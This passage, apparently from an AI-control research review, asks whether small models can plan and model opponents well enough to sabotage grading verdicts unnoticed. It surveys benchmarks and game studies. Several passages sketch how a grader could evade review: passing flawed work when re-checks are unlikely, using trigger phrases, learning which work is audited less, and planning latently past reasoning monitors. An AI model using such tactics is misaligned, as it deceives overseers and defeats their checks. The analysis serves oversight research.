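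Researchers also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, to check whether models had simply seen the puzzle in training. It keeps the logic but replaces the names with nonsensical ones (*LLMs as Planning Formalizers*, 2025). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that ordinary language models did consistently badly on this version, though much better on the original. OpenAI's o1 family, which reasons at length before answering, solved 247 of 600 disguised problems (41%) with one worked example in the prompt. On a randomised version, with no example, it solved 224 (37%). Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in both cases.

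The disguised puzzle keeps everything a planner needs, so the models must have relied partly on familiar wording. This offers an overseer only limited reassurance, because a grader's situation is probably closer to the ordinary puzzle than to the disguised one. People have written a great deal about how to fool inspectors.

Some failures on the original puzzle also came from misreading the prompt. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that models given PlanBench's own prompt often got the starting positions wrong. The researchers therefore had the model summarise the positions in a short form ("yellow on red; blue; orange") before planning.

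These results come mostly from closed models of unpublished size, so they can't show how the ability to find plans changes between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

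Shojaee and colleagues tested several models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a related model with 32 billion parameters. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some level of difficulty. Near that level the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, made almost no difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried this.

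Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. Models sometimes deliberately stopped a long list of moves early, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were nearly always right, though there were few trials.

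Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made the same criticism.

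Shojaee and colleagues then dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but defended their main finding. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could have reached the output limit. Lawsen accepts that most models' accuracy collapsed well below the 12 or 13 disks that this limit would have allowed, and suggests that they stopped early by choice. But stopping early to save space does not easily explain a wrong move at move 40. Shojaee and colleagues also thought that a correct program would reveal little about reasoning, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

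Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different abilities. The Tower of Hanoi results look like failures to carry out a plan, since the models made dozens of correct moves before going wrong and did no better when the prompt gave them the method. River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence of trouble finding a plan. It takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions were valid only up to about the fourth, even though the model was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web. A lack of familiar examples could also explain the poor results on Mystery Blocksworld.

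### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that did not require them to find a plan. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and at first did not let them write out any reasoning.

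All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without one.

A simple model shows why small differences in accuracy matter so much on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

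pⁿ = 0.5

n × ln p = ln 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At an accuracy of 0.90 per step, n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.90 = −0.693 / −0.105 ≈ 6.6, so the chance of getting every step right drops below one half at the seventh step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to one half |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

A model that scores 99.9% on a test of single steps can work about ten times as long as one that scores 99%. A model can therefore fail a long task even when it is very good at every step.

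The assumption of constant accuracy fails in these experiments. At a constant accuracy, a model would fall below one half within 15 turns only if that accuracy were about 95% or lower. Qwen3-32B fell that far despite being almost perfect on the first turn, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that the length of a conversation itself lowers accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A model tends to make more mistakes when the conversation already contains its own mistakes, so its errors aren't independent.

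Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length but still made more errors after seeing earlier ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such increase, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning matters little for the formula, which assumes that a task has already failed at the first error. It matters a great deal for tasks that tolerate some mistakes or let a model correct them. It also means that a model's average accuracy over a long run will understate how long it can go without an error, because the average includes the turns after the first error.

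Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when they didn't have to remember anything from earlier turns. Their main difficulty was keeping track of a changing state, and their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total, even if they received the numbers directly.

The results also depended heavily on whether a model could write out its reasoning. Even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single response without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5, which could write out its reasoning, managed 2,176. Some errors were failures to follow instructions rather than arithmetic mistakes. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out the calculation in the space reserved for the answer, which the researchers had forbidden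 and counted as a mistake.

### Preparing a rhyme in advance

A model might also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that this could let a model scheme without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Most of the evidence is only about whether a model writing a poem chooses its rhyme before it writes the line.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the second line, its activations already contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words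 before the rhyme also changed, so the model had apparently been choosing them to lead up to it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but they found no sign that it had prepared the rhyme. The representations of "habit" affected its output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

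The same small model sometimes planned when writing code, so one poem is poor evidence that a 2-billion-parameter model can't plan. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. While it was choosing an earlier comma, its activations already favoured the "1" it would need later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this signal, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks the model solved, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified.

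Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about small models in *What's the plan?*. At the end of a couplet's first line, they steered 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters towards a different rhyme for the second line. Gemma 2 9B, for example, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before a rhyme led up to it, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, although the evidence of planning was weaker in smaller models.

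Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used a different test on 14 models. They took a model's activations from a poem whose first line ends in, say, "fear", and copied them into a poem whose first line ends in "fright". They did this at either the last word of the line or the line break after it, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows some of the results from copying the activations in every layer.

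| Model family | Parameters (billions) | New rhyme after copying at the last word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 15% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 37% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 59% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 75% | 2% |

Copying at the last word is close to changing the word itself, so an effect there shows mainly that the model uses the word it has to rhyme with. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the model must have carried the rhyme forward before starting the next line. Only Gemma 3 27B showed a large effect there. Probes could also detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in other large models, but those models did not seem to use it. The figures come from only five pairs of poems.

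Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A model that looks back at "fright" while writing each word might favour words that lead to "night" without having stored anything at the line break. Maar and colleagues would count this as planning, while Ma and Rui looked for where a plan is stored.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter condition, that a model's representation of a later word must cause it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when "an" was correct, while the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were in between. They had some of the mechanism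 but often didn't activate it, and strengthening their representations of the coming word greatly improved their choices.

In rhyming tests, the larger Qwen3 models could be steered to a new ending, but the words before it did not make that ending any easier to reach. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' conclusion from their own tests, which included Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen observed little complex planning at any size they tested. Taken together, the evidence suggests that models of about 2 billion parameters do some preparation over a few words, which is far less than a hidden plan to deceive an overseer would require.

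### How much planning a grader needs

A grader that answers only "pass" or "fail" needs to plan almost nothing within a verdict. Spotting a flaw and judging whether anyone will check may be difficult, but neither requires a long sequence of steps like a 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A model that fails that puzzle could still sabotage an important verdict, and the first section explained why a single sabotaged verdict may be enough.

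Repeated sabotage is harder to hide than a single act. Suppose a grader passes flawed programs only when it predicts that nobody will re-check them, and 90% of these predictions are correct. Each sabotaged verdict then has a 10% chance of reaching a reviewer, and the chance that at least one of seven does is 52%. A grader that predicted correctly 99% of the time could sabotage about 69 verdicts before the chance of exposure reached 50%.

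These figures assume independent errors, but a real grader might misread the same cue every time. They also assume that discovering one sabotaged verdict exposes the scheme. This is doubtful for a small model, because the frequent mistakes that make it look safe could also hide sabotage. A reviewer would probably take a sabotaged verdict for another ordinary mistake.

How much planning a longer scheme needs depends on its design. A grader trying to keep its error rate just below the level that triggers an audit would have to count its own wrong verdicts, and the models tested by Sinha and colleagues had difficulty keeping a running total. If developers start a new conversation for every verdict, the grader can't keep a count unless it has some other form of memory. But it could follow a rule that needs no count, such as passing any flawed program that contains a particular phrase. It could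 also pass a small, random share of flawed programs, as one of Shlegeris's readers suggested.

A small grader could carry out a complicated scheme more easily by writing out its reasoning, but overseers could then read that reasoning. Poor results without written reasoning are therefore some evidence that a small grader isn't doing long calculations silently. They are much weaker evidence that it isn't following a simple rule, especially one that another model or a person has supplied.

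None of these puzzles has an opponent. A model carrying out a long-running scheme would also need to adjust when the overseer changes its checks. Looking ahead in a card game comes closer to testing this, because the other players respond.

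## Games against other players

Games test strategic reasoning more directly than puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, because someone else also moves and the best choice can depend on what that player knows and will do next. But a player can sometimes win without modelling the opponent, as when a card player simply judges her own hand well. A grader trying to stay ahead of an overseer who keeps changing the checks would need both opponent modelling and general playing strength, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

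### A tournament of newly invented card games

Language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, so a good result at poker could come from memory. To avoid this, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that invents card games. Each is a two-player betting game with hidden cards, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, bets, may risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards, and sometimes has to choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff" at the same time as the opponent. The final hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

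Twelve models played 50 such games over 40,412 matches, each a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who their opponents were. Each two opponents played deals in pairs and swapped seats for the second, so that neither gained from having the better seat.

Shadarevian and colleagues then gave each model a rating, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the margin between those models:

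expected margin of A over B = rating of A − rating of B

The margin is A's gain minus B's gain, so if A wins 3 chips from B, the margin is 6. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Model | Rating (chips per game) |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-6-astra | +0.72 |
| gpt-5.4 | +0.64 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | +0.45 |
| gemma-4-31b | +0.05 |
| deepseek-v3.1 | −0.14 |
| qwen-3.5 | −0.55 |
| llama-3.3-70b | −2.56 |

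Gemma-4-31b has an expected margin of 0.05 − (−2.56) = 2.61 over llama-3.3-70b, so it wins about 1.3 chips per game. It loses only about a third of a chip per game to gpt-6-astra. A developer who took llama-3.3-70b as typical of its size would badly underestimate a newer model less than half as large. The order at the top is uncertain because gpt-6-astra joined the tournament late and met fewer opponents.

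The gap between the best and worst models was wider in games where a good move depends on how later phases turn out. It was 1.8 chips in the third of the games where this mattered least, 3.0 in the middle third, and 5.0 in the third where it mattered most. Higher stakes explain some of the widening. On the eight hardest games, the gap was 1.7 times its usual size, but 1.35 times after adjusting for how much money typically changes hands in each game.

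Ten of the models also ranked in almost the same order in six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, as they did in the ratings. The ratings were less reliable for individual weak models. The results of llama-3.3-70b varied far more than any other model's between games with similar properties, so a single game would be a poor test of it.

### Strong play without a model of the opponent

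A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss always has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average when the players take each seat equally often. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy, and a player can follow it without knowing anything about the opponent.

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute the equilibrium for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In the tournament, too, weaker models lost mostly through mistakes about basic hand strength, so their low ratings are poor evidence of how well they can reason about another player.

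An equilibrium opponent also gives a clever player nothing to exploit. To test whether models could exploit an opponent, the researchers had three models write complete strategies as programs, and other models then played against the programs. In some matches, the player could read the program's strategy in the rules. This was worth an extra 0.72 chips per game on average. On five games, the researchers could also compute the best and worst possible replies to each program, and scored the players from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

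| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The two frontier models played almost perfectly once they knew what the opponent would do. On these five games, llama-3.3-70b gained nothing from the same information. Over all 20 games in the experiment it gained 0.45 chips, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.55 to a gain of 1.53, so it is unclear whether the model can use such information.

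Another model then rated 9,778 samples of the players' written reasoning. In games where hidden cards mattered most, players who reasoned more about hidden cards won more, and in games where later phases mattered most, players who planned ahead more won more. Reasoning about the opponent had no such benefit. This is not very surprising because, as Shadarevian and colleagues point out, a player who sees one deal and then forgets it has little chance to learn an opponent's habits. Their tournament is therefore good evidence about playing strength but barely tests opponent modelling.

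### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the same opponent many times, which gave the models a chance to learn from earlier rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4 always betrayed the other player after being betrayed once.

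The models did worse when they had to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. A simple solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 failed to settle into this pattern. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own could improve its coordination, which suggests that it could make useful predictions but normally either did not make them or did not act on them.

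### A secret code that newer models misjudge

In the word game Decrypto, two teammates try to communicate in front of an eavesdropper. The teammates share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, one teammate (the encoder) receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other teammate and the eavesdropper then each guess the code. Everyone sees the answer afterwards, so the eavesdropper gradually learns what sort of word goes with each number. The encoder therefore needs hints that are clear to a teammate who knows the keywords but not to an eavesdropper who has only seen the earlier hints.

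In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) found that larger models generally played better. They also recorded ten games between human teams and a model eavesdropper, then replaced the human who guessed the codes with various models. The human teams had won 40% of these games. The win rate fell to 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessing, 3% with Llama 3.1 70B and zero with Llama 3.1 8B. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the ExploreToM stories did slightly worse than the original as both guesser and eavesdropper, which fits the poor transfer that Sarangi and Salam found after training on such stories.

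The game also contains two tests of theory of mind, and some of the stronger players did worse on these. In one test, after the eavesdropper guesses the keywords incorrectly, the researchers reveal them and ask what it had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think. Most models' answers reflected that neither eavesdropper could have known the real keywords, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No model could reproduce its own earlier guess more than about 10% of the time.

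In the other test, the encoder gives its hints and then predicts what the eavesdropper will guess. The eavesdropper guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns. Llama 3.1 70B predicted a correct guess on only some turns, but the newer models predicted one on nearly every turn, even the first, when the eavesdropper has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. A reminder that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords made no difference.

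The newer models' predictions were correct more often than Llama's. But an encoder that always predicts the true code will be correct whenever the eavesdropper succeeds, which is about 52% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore wouldn't show that the encoder had failed to account for what she knows.

The models' predictions don't seem to have guided their play, because an encoder that expects its hints to fail should have chosen different ones. A grader with this flaw would tend to assume that reviewers know everything it knows. It would then be too cautious about sabotage, if its predictions affected its choices at all.

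### From history to action

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, break opponent modelling into a chain:

history → forecast → best reply → action → payoff

The history is the record of what both players have done and earned so far. The player uses it to forecast the opponent's next move, works out the best reply to that forecast, and plays it. The result is added to the history for the next round. A model can fail at any of these steps, and it's impossible to tell which one from the payoff alone.

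They tested this with a form of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gets 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider gets the reverse. Suppose the hider goes left 70% of the time. A seeker who counts the hider's past choices will soon go left every time, for an expected payoff per round of:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

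Over a 50-round match, that comes to 20 points. The seeker has not inferred anything about the hider's beliefs, and it does not need an accurate forecast. Going left is the best reply whether the seeker puts the chance of "left" at 51% or 99%, so its forecasts could become much better or worse without affecting its score.

Counting the hider's past moves stops working once the hider also counts the seeker's. A hider who notices that the seeker always goes left will start going right. To stay ahead, the seeker has to predict what the hider expects it to do, which requires reasoning about the hider's beliefs.

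A player who chooses by flipping a coin will average zero against any opponent, so a model that loses steadily must be following some pattern that its opponent has learned to exploit.

### Hide-and-seek against an opponent that learns

Xie and colleagues used programs as opponents, so they knew exactly what each one believed and how likely it was to make each move. One of the simplest opponents repeats its last choice after winning and switches after losing. The most sophisticated one they used throughout, ToM2, models a player who is also modelling it. Each result is an average over 20 matches of 50 rounds.

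Larger Qwen2.5 models did not consistently do better against ToM2. The 3-billion-parameter model scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model did worse in both roles, at −13.0 and −16.1. A score of −13 means winning 37% of the rounds, which is worse than the expected result of choosing at random. The larger model may have done worse because its play was more regular and so easier to predict, though the study did not test this.

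The same 72-billion-parameter model was very good at exploiting a pattern in someone else's play. In one of the roles against the simple repeat-or-switch opponent, it scored 48 out of a possible 50 in every match. Other models show a similar contrast:

| Model | Role | Against the repeat-or-switch opponent | Against ToM2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B, with written reasoning | Hider | +43.9 | −1.8 |
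| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | Hider | +30.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after reinforcement learning | Seeker | +38.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after reinforcement learning | Hider | +33.4 | +0.5 |

Testing these models only against the simple opponent would make them look excellent at reading other players. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap. As hider against ToM2, gpt-oss-20b won between 47% and 48% of rounds at low, medium and high effort.

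Xie and colleagues also asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 9 more points per match as hider against ToM2, but there was no reliable difference when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5 32B scored about 27 fewer points as seeker and 32 fewer as hider against the repeat-or-switch opponent. An ambiguous instruction in the prompt may explain part of the drop as hider, and the runs being compared were made at different times.

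As seeker, Qwen2.5 7B often failed at the basic step of using its own forecast. It should choose the place where it expects the hider to go, but the reply it called best matched its forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider, it should choose the other place, and it did so in 959 of 1,000. It apparently leaned towards avoiding the predicted place in both roles, so better forecasts would have helped it little as seeker.

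### Better play without accurate beliefs

Training greatly improved the scores. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 9,600 decisions from earlier matches, each labelled with the best reply to what the opponent did next. Before training, the model lost to ToM2 by 13.5 points as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by 1.2 as hider. Both later results are close to zero, the expected score from choosing by coin flip, so the model may have learned mainly to be less predictable. It still lost to GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points as hider.

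Another version of this training, which also taught the model to fill in the steps of the chain, improved its play in both roles too. The researchers then measured the mean squared error of the model's forecasts and beliefs (the average squared difference from the true values, so lower is better) and compared it with that of a forecaster that always answers "50%".

| | Before training | After training | Always answering 50% |
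| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of the opponent's next move | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Report of what the opponent expects | not given | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Training improved the model's forecasts, but they were still much worse than assigning equal probability to every possibility. These figures come from only six short matches, but they show that a model can become harder to beat without becoming able to report what its opponent believes.

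Reinforcement learning separated consistency from accuracy even more clearly. One run rewarded the model for accurate probabilities and for keeping the steps of the chain consistent. Its forecasts, replies and actions agreed with each other more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than always predicting 50%.

Training Qwen2.5 7B directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt described the type of opponent. The model's forecast error was 0.012 with this description and 0.052 on the same decisions without it. The researchers then trained the model further, leaving the description out of half the examples. This lowered the error without a description to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of further training on examples that all included it. Forecasts improved for the two opponents that model other players but got worse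 for one that only counts, so the model could learn to infer more from the history of some opponents but not all.

### Information that someone else supplies

GPT-5.4 was also better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. When given the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs, it predicted the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than answering 50% every time would have been.

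Xie and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 what the opponent expected the player to do next. It chose the best reply in 52 of 54 decisions (96%), compared with 36 of 54 (67%) when it estimated this expectation itself. It chose worse when given beliefs copied from unrelated matches than when given the correct ones, so the content of the belief mattered, not just the presence of an extra number. However, the 54 decisions came from only six matches, and a simple rule could turn the opponent's expectation into the right move without deeper reasoning.

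A grader that cannot infer what its reviewers expect might still act on a sentence that states their expectations, such as one in the work it is grading. GPT-5.4 is too capable to represent a small grader here, and the evidence on smaller models is mixed. After training, Qwen2.5 7B made good use of a description of its opponent, but llama-3.3-70b did not measurably benefit from reading its opponent's entire strategy in the card games.

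### Beliefs that models do not act on

A model can also play badly despite having accurate information about the game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to examine the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B during three kinds of game. In the simplest kind, two players repeatedly choose A or B, the prompt lists the payoffs, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean an estimate of a hidden fact like this probability, which need not be about anyone's mind.

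The researchers trained the probes on the models' activations just before each choice, and also asked the models for their estimates in words. The probes were more accurate than the stated estimates in four out of five comparisons. The exception was a party game in which one player has to work out a secret word. For that game, the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations.

In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by always choosing the best reply to the belief the probe found. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Acting on the probed belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

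The 95% includes games where the gain would have been tiny, and a model that spreads its probability over both actions will always earn a little less than a model that puts it all on the better action. But the conclusion held when Sobotka and colleagues counted only each model's most likely action, and it also held for the beliefs the models stated in words.

Some of the models' losses came from a bias toward the letter A rather than from poor strategy. When the best reply was labelled A, the probability of choosing it was often above 90%, but it was much lower when the best reply was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter and not the first option. Low payoffs alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the models could not read their opponents.

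These beliefs may also be simpler than the word "belief" suggests. A basic statistical predictor, given only the record of play, estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did. For this task, the belief could be little more than a count, like the one that scores 0.4 points a round in hide-and-seek. But when the opponent was one of two types, the same predictor did no better than chance at telling them apart, while the probes did better, so the models must have inferred something that was not obvious from the record.

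Models could also play well when the probes could not find a belief about the opponent's type. In one version of the game, the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, and the probes were least accurate at identifying which type a model was facing. Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, and Qwen3 32B did so 86% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first inferring its type.

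Steering the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved their choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, where chance would give 50%. This is further evidence that the link from belief to action is weak. Writing the probed belief into the prompt changed their choices more, but did not reliably increase their payoffs. This conflicts with GPT-5.4's success in using supplied beliefs, although GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, reasoned before it answered, and received exact beliefs in a simpler game.

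The models' beliefs also became less responsive as a game went on. At first, their estimates shifted by about as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) requires. By round 10, the correlation between their actual shifts and the correct ones had fallen by more than half. A model like this might be slow to notice that an overseer had changed the checks. The stated beliefs of reasoning models such as GPT-5 lost responsiveness more slowly.

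Larger models did not always have more accurate beliefs. Among Qwen3 models, the one with 32 billion parameters was the most accurate on average, but whether the 8-billion- or 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate depended on the task. The researchers left smaller models out of their main experiments because those models had trouble following the rules or the required format. A low score from such a model could therefore result from a failure to follow instructions.

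The gap between belief and action is smaller in newer models. In 8.5% of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs. That share rose to 28.1% in games with three actions.

### Applying a belief outside games

Models show a similar gap when reasoning about stories. *SimpleToM* (2024) separately tests whether a model can infer what a character knows, predict what the character will do, and judge whether that behaviour was reasonable. Even frontier models of the time were much better at inferring what a character knew than at using that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour, and their results varied greatly between types of situation. Saxena and colleagues later found the same gap in Llama 3.1 8B.

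Persuasion also requires changing what someone else believes. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a task in which persuading someone takes several steps. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) builds on that work and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. If that conclusion is right, a model's success at persuading someone does not show that it worked out what that person was thinking.

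Models can coordinate with each other without much reasoning about each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models try to pick the same option from a list as a partner they could not talk to. The models often did as well as people or better. But gpt-oss-120b did no better when it reasoned for longer, and its elaborate arguments often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first item on a randomly ordered list.

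Models from the same family matched each other's choices especially often because their answers were less varied. This is a little worrying when a small model is used to grade a larger one from the same developer. If the two share enough habits, they might settle on the same signal for work that should pass, without either reasoning about the other. Aharon and colleagues did not test anything like grading, however.

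### When the opponent is an overseer

Suppose reviewers re-check 70% of a grader's verdicts on payment code but only 10% of its verdicts on internal tools, and the grader can see which verdicts they re-checked. The grader could count the re-checks and learn that sabotaged verdicts on internal tools are less likely to be caught. This is the same kind of problem as the hider who goes left 70% of the time, which models that lose badly to ToM2 can solve. A low score against a sophisticated opponent therefore wouldn't be reassuring about a grader whose overseers follow a fixed routine.

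The grader can count what happened to its earlier verdicts only if it is given a record of them, though. In all the repeated games, the prompt listed every previous round.

Overseers can also make the record less useful to the grader by re-checking verdicts at random, at the same rate for every kind of work. The grader could still gamble on not being caught, but modelling the overseers would not help it find work that is less likely to be re-checked.

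The best support for the capability-limit argument comes from these games, in which the overseer adapts. Without special training, Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters lost to an opponent that was modelling them. A grader is in roughly the same position when its reviewers study its mistakes and move their checks accordingly. But ordinary training on past matches brought a 7-billion-parameter model from a heavy loss to about break-even, without giving it accurate beliefs about its opponent. A developer who relied on small models being easy to outplay would have to repeat the test after every round of training.

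## Whether smaller models notice and respond to oversight

In the games against an opponent that learns, the prompt told the model that it was playing against someone. A model acting as a grader may not be told that anyone will check its work, and would have to infer from the text whether anyone is likely to. The closest thing researchers have measured is evaluation awareness, which they test by showing a model a prompt or conversation and either asking it whether this is a test or training a probe on its activations.

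Studies usually report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

This only roughly matches a grader's situation. A grader would need to predict whether someone will re-check a particular verdict, and a model could be good at recognising benchmark questions without being able to make that prediction.

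### The disagreement over size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, meaning that multiplying a model's size by a given factor multiplies its awareness by a fixed factor. They built a probe for each layer of each model by comparing the model's activations for the two possible answers to 203 short questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. They then applied the probes to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models can tell about their own circumstances. The probes separated tests from ordinary prompts better in larger models.

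The evidence for this trend is thin, however. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two of the four model families at only two sizes each, and a third at only one. For each model, they plotted only the best layer, and larger models have more layers to choose from. They also scored probes by distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked most prompts the wrong way round would count as strong. They left the Qwen 2.5 models out of the main analysis because awareness did not rise with size in that family, which looked anomalous. They suspected that these models' training data included benchmark data.

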